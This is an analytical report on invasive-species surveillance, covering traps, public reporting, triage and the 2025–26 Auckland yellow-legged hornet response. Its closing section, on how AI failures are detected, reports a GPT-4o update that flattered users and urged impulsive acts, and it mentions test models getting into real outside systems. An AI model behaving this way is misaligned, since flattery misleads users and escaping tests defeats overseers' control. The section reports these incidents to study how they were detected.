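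Western Australia replaced these surveys with settlement plates. Port staff hang racks of small plastic plates about a metre below the surface, where drifting larvae can attach and grow. After about two months, they pull up the racks, photograph them and send the growth for DNA metabarcoding. Until 2016, specialists identified the growth by eye, which favoured common species that had grown large enough to recognise. Staff put the plates in twice a year at 11 ports, for about 10% of the old system's annual cost.

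McDonald and colleagues acknowledge that the plates sample only a limited part of each port. The plates are also better suited to barnacles, sea squirts and other organisms that attach to hard surfaces than to crabs. Wellington and McDonald (2026), in *The use of eDNA for Invasive Marine species surveillance and detection*, report that after ten years the state also tests water and plankton, and uses qPCR for particular species. They call the approach highly effective. It is cheaper and more frequent than what it replaced, but New Zealand's count of new species is better evidence that a port survey can make first detections.

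### What Forest Watch Australia's empty traps show

Besides inspecting trees, Forest Watch Australia ran 213 insect traps in 2024–25 for 33,599 trap days, an average of 158 days per trap. The traps caught no exotic forest pests either. Plant Health Australia presents the season's data as helping to maintain the country's pest-free status. But trap days measure effort rather than the chance of catching a pest that is present, since a trap with a useless lure adds as many trap days as one with an excellent lure.

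Plant Health Australia lists 18 target species and groups, but the programme uses traps for only seven of them, all beetles. For the other 11, which include termites, fungi, a group of nematodes and two moths, it relies on tree inspections and reports. (Another national programme has traps for one of the moths, the spongy moth, formerly called the gypsy moth.) The 33,599 trap days therefore provide no evidence about sudden oak death, for example.

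Suppose a longhorn beetle occupies 1 km² of a 10 km² port district that has one randomly placed trap. If a trap inside the infested area detects the beetle 60% of the time, as in the New Zealand port model, the trap's overall sensitivity is 6%. If the beetle had a 10% chance of being in the district before the season, the formula for absence lowers that chance only to 9.5% after an empty trap. Ten empty traps would lower it to about 6%. If the beetle would have spread across the whole district by now, one empty trap would lower it to 4.3%. An empty trap is therefore almost no evidence against a new pest, though it is fair evidence against a widespread one.

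To calculate real figures, the programme would need to know:

- **The chance of capture for each target.** Nobody would release live foreign beetles in Melbourne to measure it, but researchers could run the same traps and lures where the species is native.
- **Where the traps stood.** A trap among trees beside a warehouse that unpacks foreign timber is worth more than one in a distant park.
- **Whether each trap worked all season.** Regular catches of common local beetles are a useful check, although they don't prove that the lure attracts the target.
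- **Whether the laboratory would have recognised the pest.** Supervisors can test this by slipping preserved specimens into routine samples.
- **How large a population the programme aims to find, and how likely each pest was to have arrived.** Without these, there is no way to turn a zero into a probability.

The programme also uploaded 23,191 records of absence to a national database. That is far more than the number of trees and monthly trap checks combined, so one check apparently produced records for several pests. The records are useful to exporters, who may have to show buyers abroad that someone checked for a pest. In *Combining surveillance, diagnostics, and collections to demonstrate pest area freedom*, Carnegie, Trollip and colleagues (2025) propose strengthening the evidence that an area is free of a pest by combining traps, tree inspections, plantation surveys, public reports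 and old museum records. This makes sense if each source could have found the pest independently. The museum records need particular care, because specialists have since renamed or split some species, and many old specimens have no DNA sequence.

How long trapping continues also matters, because a small population missed in one season may be large enough to find in the next. APHIS (2025), the US plant health agency, declares the Asian longhorned beetle eradicated from an area only after at least four years without finding one. Its crews know which neighbourhoods to search and which beetle to look for, whereas Forest Watch Australia was in its third year and had 213 traps to cover a continent.

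## Collecting and checking reports from the public

A trap can catch only what comes near it, and no government can afford to put one in every garden. The public is already in most places where a new species might turn up, but most of what people see never reaches anyone who could act on it.

### From an encounter to a confirmed report

In *The contribution of passive surveillance to invasive species management*, Hester and Cacho (2017) multiply the probabilities that the species is present, that a person detects it, and that the person then reports it. In *The role of passive surveillance and citizen science in plant health*, Brown, Pérez-Sierra and colleagues (2020) add that the person must know how to notify the authorities. The table splits the process into six steps, with invented figures for each person who lives near a new pest.

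| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| The person comes across the organism | 60% | Sending volunteers to particular places |
| They notice it | 30% | Training |
| They think it odd | 30% | Awareness campaigns |
| They know where to report it | 50% | One well-known hotline or app |
| They report it | 50% | A short form, a reward, a legal duty |
| Somebody identifies it correctly and in time | 80% | Photographs, specimens, enough specialists |

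These figures multiply to about 1.1%. If 100 people live nearby and each independently has that chance, the chance of at least one confirmed report is 66%. A campaign that doubled the third figure would raise that chance to 89%.

The last step is rarely independent for each report, because all the reports usually go to the same office. If the office has a single 80% chance of recognising the species, the 66% falls to 59%. Michigan had this problem in 2001, when arborists' calls about dying ash trees reached the state university but nobody there could identify the beetle.

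Hester and Cacho knew of only one published set of real estimates of these chances, for fire ants in Queensland. The public's chance of detection there was 2% a month in urban areas and 1% in rural ones, or about 22% and 11% a year. The data cover periods both with and without publicity, so they do not show how much the publicity helped.

### Which insects people report

Caley, Welvaert and Barry (2019), in *Crowd surveillance*, measured how an insect's appearance affects how likely people are to report it. They took 278 species of beetles and bugs (the order that includes aphids and stink bugs) that the public had recorded in Australia's national biodiversity database over two years, and compared them with 196 species that only professionals had recorded. Two of the researchers scored each species from 0 to 4 for colour, pattern and unusual shape. The analysis allowed for the size of each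 species' range and how much wildlife recording took place there.

Each extra point for pattern multiplied the odds of a report by 3.3, each point for colour by 2.0 and each point for shape by 1.7. Each extra millimetre of length multiplied the odds by 1.1, so a 15 mm insect had about 2.6 times the odds of a 5 mm one. Known pests had 15.4 times the odds of other species (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 36.9), perhaps because people see the damage or because pests are more numerous.

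The researchers then predicted how likely the public would be to report various foreign pests within a year, if each had spread over 100 km² in an area with a typical amount of wildlife recording. The predictions ranged from 2% to 97%. The tiny, plain Russian wheat aphid had a 3% chance of being reported, and the boldly striped Colorado potato beetle had a 78% chance according to the paper's text, though a picture caption gives 98%. Events in Australia fit the low predictions. The aphid spread across the south of the country for possibly two years without a citizen report, and another small insect, the tomato potato psyllid, had reached hundreds of premises before anyone detected it.

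Even the high predictions are probably too optimistic for a new arrival. They treat the species as a pest, but a small population may not yet have done any visible damage. Without the pest effect, the beetle's 78% falls to about 34%. The predictions are also for an area of 100 km², a hundred times the size at which European eradications of arthropods began to fail much more often. At 1 km² and without the pest effect, the model would give about 11%, although this extrapolates from species already living in Australia. However, the study counted only uploads to wildlife databases, so it left out growers and householders who would have telephoned instead.

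### What each kind of programme changes

A hotline is useful for species nobody expected, because a caller can describe anything. But descriptions are hard to judge over the phone. Hester and Cacho cite a three-year count in which only 2% of the public's calls to New Zealand's hotline proved correct, although those calls produced 49% of the country's new detections.

Photo apps make identification easier, since each report can include a photo, a date and a map location. Britain's Asian Hornet Watch also has an identification guide and sends reports straight to the people who check them. *Citizen science is a vital partnership for invasive alien species management* (Pocock, Adriaens and colleagues, 2023) reports that the app's developers built it before the hornet reached Britain and promoted it to beekeepers, who are especially likely to see one. But an app for one species does little to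 help find others, and people have to know it exists.

Awareness campaigns help people recognise an unusual find and know whom to tell. *Join the ant hunt* (McNaught, Wylie and Horlock, 2017) describes the media campaigns, mail-outs, training events and school visits with detection dogs used by Brisbane's fire ant programme. In 2008 the programme began paying AU$500 for reports of new nests. *People power invaluable in stamping out invasive ants* (Burdon, 2017) quotes Hester's view that rewards are particularly useful when public interest is fading, and newspaper stories about the Brisbane reward gave the ants extra publicity.

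A single event seems to have a local and short-lived effect. In the Brisbane data, the influence of events held the year before appeared to extend about 4.2 km. When the analysis included events from all earlier years, the distance was only about 1 km. The data were too variable for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that a campaign has to keep returning to the same suburbs.

Trained volunteers are better than casual observers at nearly every step, but there are far fewer of them. Britain's Observatree project trains people to survey trees for 22 priority pests and diseases. Brown and colleagues warn that such networks need a large investment in training and feedback to keep volunteers motivated. Volunteers who follow a set route can also record where they found nothing, which casual observers rarely do. Some amateurs need no training, such as the plant gall enthusiast who supplied the official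 laboratory with England's first oriental chestnut gall wasps.

A legal duty to report, such as New Zealand's, can influence only people who have already noticed something and suspect it matters. In New Zealand, the duty's effect is hard to separate from that of publicity. Pocock and colleagues cite a finding that 35% to 40% of New Zealanders say they always or usually watch for unusual pests or weeds, though people probably overstate how carefully they look. A duty could also discourage reports from anyone who fears punishment, such as the owner of an escaped illegal pet.

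Agencies can combine these methods with professional searches. *Public participation required for the broad-scale eradication of electric ants from Queensland* models one such combination. In the model, covering more ground with sniffer dogs and baited lures raised the cost without bringing eradication sooner. The most cost-effective plan was to keep dog and lure searches at their existing level, check more garden-waste sites more often, and spend more on seeking and answering public reports.

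### Triage and the British hornet reports

Most public reports are wrong, so an agency needs cheap checks first and expensive ones last. A typical sequence runs as follows.

1. The hotline or app records the date, the exact place and a photograph, and asks the person to keep any dead specimen.
2. Staff close reports that clearly show a common species, and ask for a better picture if they can't tell.
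3. A specialist examines the remaining photographs.
4. An inspector visits the plausible sites, starting with those where the species is not yet known or could spread fastest.
5. A laboratory confirms the species from a specimen or its DNA.
6. Staff tell the person the result and log every report, including the wrong ones.

At New Zealand's rate of 2%, staff receive 49 wrong reports for each correct one. If they can dismiss each wrong report from a photograph in ten minutes, they spend about eight hours doing so for every correct report. If each wrong report needs a half-day visit, they spend about 25 working days.

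In the fire ant programme, the share of public reports that were correct rose from 1.1% to 6.1% over the first ten years, so the number of wrong reports for each correct one fell from about 90 to 15. Hester and Cacho cite this as a sign that public engagement had become more effective, but it may only mean that there were more nests to find.

Britain's longest test of triage has been the yellow-legged hornet (or Asian hornet), which preys on honeybees. *Yellow-legged Hornet monitoring and eradication in the UK* (2025), from the government's Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA), reports one or two sightings and nests a year from 2016 to 2022, then 72 nests in 2023. The Particle.news summary *UK Issues Asian Hornet Alert After First Confirmed Nest in Wales* gives 544 credible reports, 176 verified sightings and 161 destroyed nests for 2025. BALI's *Landscapers urged to look out for yellow-legged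 hornets* (2026) reports another 62 sightings and 16 nests by 23 July 2026, with about as many sightings as by the same point in 2025.

If each verified sighting in 2025 came from a different credible report, 32% of credible reports led to a verified sighting. The share of all public reports that did so was probably much lower, because the word "credible" suggests that staff had already dismissed many others. The other 368 credible reports were not necessarily wrong, since several people may have seen hornets from the same nest, or the hornet may have left before an inspector arrived.

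The National Bee Unit, the agency's bee inspectorate, keeps a public log of who found each hornet, when they saw it and when a laboratory confirmed it. A hornet that an inspector found in East Sussex in June 2024 was confirmed two days later. The log also shows that some people report a sighting some time later, and faster laboratory work cannot shorten that delay.

Britain has since stopped routinely sending hornets and nests for laboratory analysis. Defra's *Yellow-legged hornet, also known as Asian hornet* (2020), a government page last updated in December 2025, attributes the change, which applies from 2026, to an increase in suspected sightings and field officers' skill at identifying the species. Specialists can usually confirm a sighting from a photograph. This is sensible for a familiar insect, but identifying a species new to the country still requires a specimen and laboratory analysis.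 The work is also seasonal. UKCEH's *Citizen scientists rally to combat growing yellow-legged Asian hornet threat* notes that sightings typically peak from September onwards, when there are more hornets to see.

### Alerts from wildlife platforms

Many people who photograph an odd animal post the picture on iNaturalist or in a Facebook group to find out what it is, and never think of telling the government. Roe and colleagues describe automated systems that check such records and raise an alert, which can prompt regulators to begin a formal assessment.

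A basic system compares the species name and location in each new record with a list. Most lists contain species that a government already considers a threat. *Development of Integrated Passive and Active Surveillance* (Caley, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) argues instead for a "permitted" list of species known to live in the country. A record of any other species would trigger a check, and a second step would decide whether it needed action. This could catch the many arriving species that are on no watch list. It would also produce more false alarms, from misidentifications, escaped pets and species that specialists have renamed.

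Either list works only after somebody has identified the animal correctly. Sharing a picture helps because more people see it. If each viewer independently has a 1% chance of recognising the species and reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 63% with 100 viewers and 99% with 500. In one case described in the 2022 report, a Sydney resident saw an unusual snake and posted a photograph in a Facebook identification group, which had about 71,000 members by July 2022. A moderator called a reptile handler, and within hours the authorities had seized the snake, an illegally kept boa from Central or South America. In 2015, police on the Gold Coast mistook a boa reported by a member of the public for a native carpet python and let it go.

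The same report concludes that using software to search social media for invasive species would add significant cost without finding many more of them. Pocock and colleagues mention a cheaper idea, a chatbot that replies to people in Facebook groups and explains how to submit their records officially.

### How image recognition changes the workload

Image recognition can give a person an answer immediately, but it saves specialists' time only if the agency lets it reject some reports. In Spain's Mosquito Alert, three specialists still check every picture after the software has classified it. By the end of 2024, people in Spain had sent 56,886 reports of adult mosquitoes, which comes to about 170,000 checks at three per report. The specialists are volunteers, 25 of them in Spain. According to Eritja and colleagues, 18,398 of the reports, or 32%, showed the Asian tiger mosquito.

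Suppose an agency receives 10,000 photographs, of which 200 show the target species. A program that rejects 90% of the photographs without the species and 5% of those with it would leave 1,170 for specialists, including 190 real finds. This removes 88% of the specialists' work but loses ten sightings. The loss hardly matters where people report the species every week, but it can be serious where there is only one report. In 120 Spanish municipalities, the only report of a tiger mosquito was the first detection there. A reasonable compromise is to let software close reports from places where the species is already known and have a specialist look at every picture from anywhere else.

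### Mosquito Alert and egg traps in Spain

People usually look for tiger mosquitoes with egg traps, small dark containers of water in which the females lay. Palmer, Oltra and colleagues (2017), in *Citizen science provides a reliable and scalable tool to track disease-carrying mosquitoes*, compared the app with almost all of Spain's egg traps in 2014 and 2015. The two methods found the mosquito in 274 municipalities where nobody had recorded it before.

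| | App | Egg traps |
|---|---|---|
| New municipalities found by this method alone | 108 | 99 |
| New municipalities found by this method, including those found by both | 175 | 166 |
| Median distance from the known front (this method alone) | 17 km | 0 km |
| Mean distance from the known front (this method alone) | 37 km | 20 km |
| Estimated cost per km² per month | €1.23 | €9.36 |

The median of 0 km for traps means that at least half of the municipalities detected with them bordered the area already known to be infested. Reports through the app revealed more distant colonies, and in at least 11 cases led field teams to set traps in a new place. Some of the detections that the table attributes to traps were therefore due to the app.

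The cost comparison overstates the app's advantage. The researchers divided each method's budget by the area it covered in each two-week period. They counted a cell of about 20 km² as covered by the app if they had located at least one participant's phone there in that period, but a person passing through is a much weaker check than a trap left in place for two weeks. The trap figure comes from a single province, Murcia, where 900 traps cost about €181,000. At that price per trap, the 1,558 traps in the study would have cost roughly €313,000, close to the app's two-year budget of €300,000. On this rough estimate, the two methods cost about the same for each new municipality. Much of the app's budget was a one-time expense for technology, so its later finds may have cost less.

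Palmer and colleagues also estimated the app's error rates using municipalities that had traps in 2015. The app detected the mosquito in 53 of the 112 municipalities where traps found it, a sensitivity of 47%. It also reported the mosquito in four of the 125 where traps found nothing, a false positive rate of about 3% if the traps missed nothing. The researchers are confident that nearly all the app's detections were real, since specialists had checked the photographs. For that to be true, the false positive rate would have to be well below 3%. A 3% rate across up to 7,495 municipalities without the mosquito would produce up to about 225 false positives, and the app flagged only 390 municipalities in total. The actual number of false positives must be lower, because nobody sent reports from many municipalities and traps may have missed mosquitoes in the four municipalities counted as false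 positives.

Eritja and colleagues reviewed twenty years of records. From 2014 to 2024, the app's first detections were on average 21.6 km from the nearest municipality known to be positive the year before, compared with 11.3 km for field sampling. The app also supplied the first report in seven of Spain's 19 regions. But the differences in distance were clearest in 2014 and 2015, and field sampling produced more of the first detections over the whole period.

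Confirmation was slow. Official lists eventually included 151 of the 335 municipalities first reported through the app, but this took an average of 2.2 years. At the time of the review, 77 of the 335 still had only one photograph as evidence, which no field team was known to have confirmed. A first report can give early warning only if somebody checks the site soon afterwards, and some Spanish regions apparently still have no active field surveillance.

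### How the fire ant estimate works

The claim that AU$1 million of public engagement matched $60 million of active search comes from an analysis of Brisbane's fire ant programme by Cacho, Reeve and colleagues (2012). They estimated what it would have cost to find the same colonies between 2006 and 2010 without public reports. They used a model to map the probability of finding ants in each place, based on the locations of known colonies and habitat suitability. They then calculated how much land trained searchers following that map would have had to cover to find every known colony.

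At $400 per hectare, the search would have cost $52 million a year, enough to cover 130,000 hectares. The programme was spending about $860,000 a year on public engagement, and dividing one by the other gives 60. (The summary of the original report instead gives a return of $52 million per $1 million, apparently without that division.)

The ratio depends heavily on the requirement to find every colony. Hester and Cacho's maps show that searching 80,000 hectares a year would have missed only 5% to 10% of them. That search would have cost $32 million, about 37 times the engagement budget. No government was likely to pay either sum, so the $60 million is the cost of a substitute, not money Queensland saved.

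The calculation also assumes there would have been no reports without the spending. Some would surely have come anyway, since fire ants sting, and a member of the public first discovered them in Queensland before there was a campaign. The calculation leaves out the cost of following up wrong reports, which made up at least 94% of all reports. It also gives only an average return, which cannot show whether another $100,000 of publicity would be worthwhile. Even if the true ratio were a tenth of the estimate, public engagement would still have been a good investment against fire ants.

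Better estimates would need data that agencies seldom keep. *Incorporating passive surveillance into invasive-species management programmes* (Cacho and Hester, 2016) recommends recording the date and location of every report, including the wrong ones, details of the person who made it, and the timing, place and cost of each publicity event. *Improving DAFF's effectiveness in engaging the community in general surveillance* (Arndt and Hester, 2025) found that Australia's agriculture department had supported almost 60 general surveillance programmes between 2018 and 2022, but nobody could tell what they had cost the department in total or whether they gave a good return.

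### What public reports miss

People rarely report small, plain insects, but large, colourful ones can go unreported too. The Japanese bush mosquito is large and conspicuous, yet it had spread across much of rural northern Spain before more than a few people reported it. *At the tip of an iceberg* attributes this partly to the mosquito's behaviour, since it causes little nuisance in the countryside, while the tiger mosquito bites aggressively in towns. Underwater and nocturnal animals are also hard to photograph, so Caley and colleagues doubted in their 2022 report that the public would find invasive fish in time.

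Some places have too few observers. In ten years, Mosquito Alert received reports of adult mosquitoes from only 30% of Spain's municipalities, and the number from each ranged from one to 4,916. The lack of reports from the other 70% is almost no evidence that the mosquito is absent there. The app partly addresses this by recording participants' approximate positions five times a day, unless they opt out, so analysts can tell whether a place with no reports lacks mosquitoes or just users. Freight yards and docks are a more serious gap, because new species often arrive there and the public usually can't enter. Caley and colleagues suggest filling gaps like these with acoustic detectors for starlings in remote parts of Western Australia and traps for Asian black-spined toads near ports.

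Volunteers also lose interest quickly. In Palmer and colleagues' study, half of the participants used Mosquito Alert for no more than 12 days, and participants were most likely to send a report just after registering. A scheme that recruited 10,000 people last year may therefore have few active observers now. Notifications can bring some of them back. After the first Japanese bush mosquito turned up in Asturias, Mosquito Alert messaged all its users in northern Spain, and their reports helped establish how far the species had spread.

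Publicity can also harm native species that resemble the invader. In France, people reporting the brown marmorated stink bug, an Asian crop pest, often send pictures of a native shield bug instead. *A crowdsourcing approach to track the expansion of the brown marmorated stinkbug* distinguishes the two by details such as the rings on the antennae and a spine under the abdomen. Few householders would check these before killing the insect. Campaigns should therefore show the native species beside the invader and ask for a photograph first. Staff can request a specimen after seeing the picture if they need one.

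## A worked case: the yellow-legged hornet in Auckland, 2025–26

Auckland's campaign against the yellow-legged hornet has used nearly every kind of surveillance in just over a year. Biosecurity New Zealand, the part of the Ministry for Primary Industries that leads the campaign, published running totals. It seldom said which method led to each find, so the totals give upper limits on what each method achieved but few exact figures.

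The hornet's yearly cycle determines which methods can work. According to Biosecurity New Zealand's *Beekeeper FAQs* (2025), a queen wakes in spring and builds a nest 5 to 10 cm wide, often in a shed or under a roof. Her eggs take about 48 days to become workers. In summer the colony often moves to a much larger nest, 60 to 80 cm tall and usually high in a tree. In autumn it produces males and new queens, which mate. The mated queens then hibernate, and all the other hornets die.

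### Two males in winter, then a queen

The first sign was two suspected male hornets that people reported in June and July 2025, one in the inner suburb of Grafton and the other in Albany, on the North Shore. In October, the Ministry for Primary Industries counted both as yellow-legged hornets, but Curtis (2025), in *MPI confirms 12 hornets in Auckland and a false alarm in Otaika*, reports that only one was confirmed.

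Finding a male in winter is worrying because a colony that has produced males has probably produced queens too. The males could instead have arrived in cargo, but Northern Hemisphere colonies would not normally be producing males in June. Later evidence also points to a local colony. Lester (2026), in *NZ may be winning the fight against the invasive yellow-legged hornet*, reports that genetic analysis suggests a single introduction in the summer of 2024/25. If so, at least one colony lived through that summer and autumn unreported.

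In July the ministry told Auckland Council, the Department of Conservation and industry groups about the hornet and sent a fact sheet to the programme that inspects beehives for exotic pests. The ministry set no traps over the winter.

In October a resident of Glenfield, on the North Shore, reported a queen starting a nest, and officers removed the nest on 17 October. KVH's *Yellow-legged hornet found nesting in Auckland* (2025) credits the resident. The large response therefore began with a public report, four months after the first male was found.

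### Empty traps and productive garden searches

The ministry began setting traps at the start of November, when it knew of four queens. By the middle of the month it had more than 180 traps near where people had found females, and staff checked every one daily. Ministry for Primary Industries (2025) reported that the traps had caught nothing, although the number of known queens had risen to seven.

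Staff had just begun a methodical search of trees, eaves and fences within 100 metres of earlier finds when they discovered two nests a little over 100 metres apart. One was about the size of a cricket ball and the other about the size of a golf ball. The Ministry for Primary Industries announced that each held a queen, bringing the total number of queens found to nine. By the end of November the total was 27. The ministry said that ground searches had found many of the queens and nests, but did not say how many.

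These figures put a rough limit on how well the traps worked. Colonies do not produce new queens until autumn, so the 18 queens found in the second half of November were already alive while the traps were catching nothing. If each queen's chance of being caught in that time had been more than about 15%, the chance of the traps missing all 18 would have been less than 5%. A low catch rate could reflect weak lures, badly placed traps or both, and we cannot tell which from the totals.

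The table shows how the response grew. Most of the figures are the ministry's, including those in *Hornet surveillance zone to expand* (December) and *Hornet tracking technology proving effective* (January). The March row comes from *Yellow-legged hornets in Kaipātiki*, an update by the local conservation group Pest Free Kaipātiki. For many of the figures, the source gives "more than" the number shown. A dash means the update used for that row gave no comparable figure.

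| Date | Queens | Nests | Public notifications | Traps | Properties searched or visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2025 | 4 | – | 800 | first being set | – |
| Mid-November | 9 | – | 2,800 | 180 | – |
| End of November | 27 | 17 | 4,000 | 600 | 2,100 |
| December | 34 | 22 | 5,610 | 650 | 3,500 |
| January 2026 | 43 | – | 9,700 | 965 | 8,300 |
| Early February | 49 | 51 | 11,060 | 1,080 | – |
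| 26 March | 75 | 127 | 15,632 | – | – |
| 14 September | 77 | 132 | 18,000 | – | – |
| By early November | 77 | 133 | 18,200 | – | – |

The September figures are from the New Zealand Government's *Hornets' eradication response enters crucial phase* (2026), and the last row is from the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Situation update* (2026). The ministry does not explain the 133rd nest. Nobody has seen a hornet since April, so it may be an old nest or a correction to the count.

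### What each method yielded

Public notifications seldom led to a hornet. Even if every queen and every nest had been a separate find, and the public had made all 210 finds, there would have been 87 notifications for each one. The real yield was lower, because many queens were inside the nests and many finds came from other methods. By 27 January there had been 10,270 notifications and 45 queens found, 32 of them with nests, and only a small number of the notifications were of hornets, according to RNZ's *More yellow-legged hornet queens found in Auckland* (2026). The share of correct notifications could be somewhat higher than these counts suggest, since a person who photographed a single worker would also have been right.

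Even wrong reports have some use, because they show where people were looking. In June the Bioeconomy Science Institute, a public research organisation, was planning to use the notifications in a model of where hornets might remain, according to the New Zealand Government's *New research to support yellow-legged hornet response* (2026).

The ministry did not publish how many hornets the traps caught, so the yield per trap is unknown. If the traps had caught all 40 queens found between mid-November and early February, the rate would be one queen for every 27 traps. The true rate must be much lower, given how many queens the search teams found in nests. The ministry also enlisted beekeepers at more than 575 registered apiaries within 11 km, but attributed no finds to them in its totals.

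Garden searches did better, at least at first. The first 2,100 properties yielded at most 20 queens, or no more than one for every 105 properties. Between the end of November and January, the teams made about 6,200 more visits and the number of queens rose by 16, so the yield was no better than one queen for every 390 visits. Such a decline is to be expected, since the teams had started with the properties closest to known nests.

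Lester puts the cost of the programme at NZ$12 million, or about NZ$90,000 per nest. Taxpayers are paying most of it. In RNZ's *Biosecurity mulls how to fund ongoing invasive yellow-legged hornet response* (2025), the ministry's head, Ray Smith, pointed out that beekeepers have not joined the agreement under which other industries share such costs. Their representatives replied that beekeepers could not afford to join.

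### Tracking hornets to their nests

By January the remaining colonies had workers and were beginning to move into the treetops, where searchers on the ground could rarely see them. The ministry had bought radio-tracking equipment from the Netherlands, and it arrived at the end of November. APHA's *Tracking technology taking on the yellow-legged hornet* (2025) describes how Britain's National Bee Unit also uses radio-tracking.

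1. Staff put out a tray of sugar water, with stones for the insects to stand on, and wait for workers to come and feed.
2. They watch which way the hornets leave and estimate how far off the nest is. A hornet carrying food home tends to fly straight, so lines drawn from two trays should cross near the nest.
3. They catch a worker, attach a transmitter weighing less than 160 mg and let it go.
4. A team follows the signal with a radio receiver. Once a hornet is carrying a transmitter, finding the nest typically takes a few hours.
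5. If the nest is high up, a drone with a thermal camera can pinpoint it, or arborists in protective suits climb to look for it. A control team then kills the colony.

The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Radio tracker use ramps up, more hornet nests found* reports that tracking had found three nests by the ministry's January update and ten of the 51 by early February. The count then rose quickly, with 17 nests found in one week of March. KVH's *Biosecurity responses update* (2026) describes radio-tracking as particularly effective in this period, but nobody has published how many of the later nests were found by tracking.

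The method needs a live worker, so it can't find a queen that is still alone in spring or a colony in a suburb where nobody has seen a hornet. It makes public reports and feeding trays more valuable because it can lead staff from a single sighting to a nest. In autumn the team also began testing cameras from the University of Exeter, which use image recognition to monitor the trays so that staff don't have to.

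By March there were many more nests than queens. Some colonies had probably built two nests, an early one and a later one in a tree, so the 133 nests probably belonged to fewer than 133 colonies. Pest Free Kaipātiki was too hopeful in concluding from the total that the teams must have been close to finding every nest. The group reasoned that one mated queen can give rise to about 100 new queens, but that figure is rough, many young queens die before they can nest, and the count includes an unknown number of second nests.

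### The dispute over the early response

The most persistent critic was Brad Windust, a biosecurity worker and former beekeeper from Northland. He argued that the males proved a nest had gone unnoticed the previous summer, and that the ministry should have spent the winter preparing. In Curtis (2025), *MPI finds fourth yellow-legged hornet queen and says traps will be used*, he asks why there were no sugar-baited traps across the region to catch queens as they came out of hibernation. RNZ's *Conservationist Brad Windust slams Biosecurity NZ over hornet response* (2025) quotes him calling reliance on the public and pamphlets "just a joke".

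The ministry replied that public reports were the most effective form of surveillance and that no trap existed specifically for this hornet. Its northern commissioner, Mike Inglis, said it had alerted its partners in July and responded "extremely quickly" once it identified the queens in October. The ministry began trapping the day RNZ published the criticism.

November's empty traps support the ministry's doubts about trapping, but they don't settle the argument because they were set after queens had started to nest. Windust wanted to catch queens earlier, and British experience suggests this can partly work. APHA reports that 19 queens were captured in spring 2024 and that inspectors found 24 nests later that year. If each nest had its own queen, trapping removed at most 44% of the queens.

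Placing the traps would have been harder in Auckland. In the winter of 2025 the only clues were two males found in suburbs some distance from Glenfield. Windust later called for trapping out to 30 km. That would have taken more than 21,000 traps, minus those that would fall in the sea, at the density of late November, when about 600 traps covered a 5 km radius. He had also said that queens usually disperse a couple of kilometres and sometimes up to 10, and the finds so far fit that range better than 30 km. Beekeepers also wanted a wider zone, and in December the ministry extended it from 5 to 11 km on the advice of its technical advisory group.

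Windust's better point was that the ministry could have prepared sooner. In July it could have convened its advisory group, ordered the trackers and trained search teams, at little cost compared with what followed, but it did all three only after the queen turned up. Ground searches began about four weeks after the first nest was found and were productive almost immediately. Starting them in October would probably have brought some finds forward, though the nests would have been smaller than a golf ball and easier to miss. Nobody knows whether the delay let any colony survive long enough to release new queens.

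### The search for hornet DNA in streams

On 26 August 2026 the Bioeconomy Science Institute announced that it would test streams and small waterways on the North Shore for the hornet's DNA. The tests are meant to show where hornets are active, so that teams can look for hidden nests and move their traps. Andrew Pugh, who leads the project, said the technique had already detected pest wasps. James Cook University's *Scientists track one of the world's most invasive ants in waterways* reports that researchers in Australia have also detected yellow crazy ants from DNA in waterways.

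A hornet is harder to detect in water samples than a fish, because its DNA has to get from a tree or a shed into the water. Rain may wash DNA in from a nest close to a stream, but a nest on a dry ridge might leave none in the water. In a suburb, storm drains can carry DNA from streets away, so a positive test would point to the whole area that drains to the sampling point. Angela McGaughran suggested to the Science Media Centre that air samplers could cover places without streams.

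A hibernating queen sheds very little DNA that could reach a stream, and a queen alone in spring sheds far less than a summer colony of hundreds, so negative results from September or October would be weak evidence that the hornets had gone. With no known nest left in Auckland, the team also cannot measure the test's sensitivity locally. A positive result could come from dead hornets. The campaign has used a poisoned bait called Vespex, which workers carry back to the nest, so there may be undiscovered dead colonies whose remains could still wash into the water.

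The institute had apparently published no results from either project by early December. The second project is a trial of more than 200 traps in Jersey, where the hornet is established, to find the best combination of trap and lure. It could also measure how strongly an empty trap indicates that no hornets are nearby.

### What two years without a hornet would show

The government says it can meet international standards for declaring eradication if two years of surveillance find no more hornets. The last sighting was in early April 2026, so the two years would end in April 2028. Authorities have eradicated the species before, in Majorca.

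The lack of detections so far is only weak evidence that the hornets are gone. From April to September any survivors would have been hibernating queens, which almost nobody would see. Detection should become more likely in spring, but only slightly at first. On 3 November 2025 response teams knew of four queens, fewer than one in ten of those alive. At least 45 must have been alive then, because teams had found that many by late January, before any colony would have produced new queens. The teams are far better equipped now, but a single surviving queen could easily have escaped them until early November 2026.

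The second year matters most because a missed colony multiplies. One introduction in the summer of 2024/25 led to dozens of nesting queens the following spring. Suppose there was a 50% chance that a queen survived the winter of 2026, and that searching has a 60% chance of finding her colony in the first season and a 95% chance of finding its descendants in the second. The chance that hornets are still present is then 29% after one season with no finds and 2% after two.

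Those figures are invented, and they assume that people keep looking. The public sent in more than 600 notifications a week in the first six weeks of the response, but only about 20 to 30 a week between late June and the ministry's latest update. Much of that drop reflects the winter, when there is little to report. But if reporting stays this low through the summer, the second figure of 95% would be too high, and a lack of reports would be weaker evidence that the hornets are absent.

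Two clear years also could not rule out a colony that had travelled by truck to a district with no traps and few people who would recognise the hornet. New hornets could still arrive in Auckland, and Lester, who also sits on the ministry's advisory group, expects the species to reach New Zealand again as its range grows overseas. If another hornet is found after 2028, comparing its DNA with that of stored specimens from 2025 and 2026 could help show whether it descends from the first population or arrived separately.

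## How problems in deployed AI systems have been noticed so far

Biosecurity agencies keep at least partial records of who finds new species. Nobody keeps such records for the AI industry as a whole, so the best evidence is a few incidents for which a developer or a victim has published dates. The four best documented involve OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Hugging Face (a website where people share AI models and data). In two, a released product began to give worse answers, and in the other two, models under test got into real computer systems outside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of these accounts about their own failures, so an outsider might judge their detection work more harshly.

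### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff spent two days watching early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April they could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

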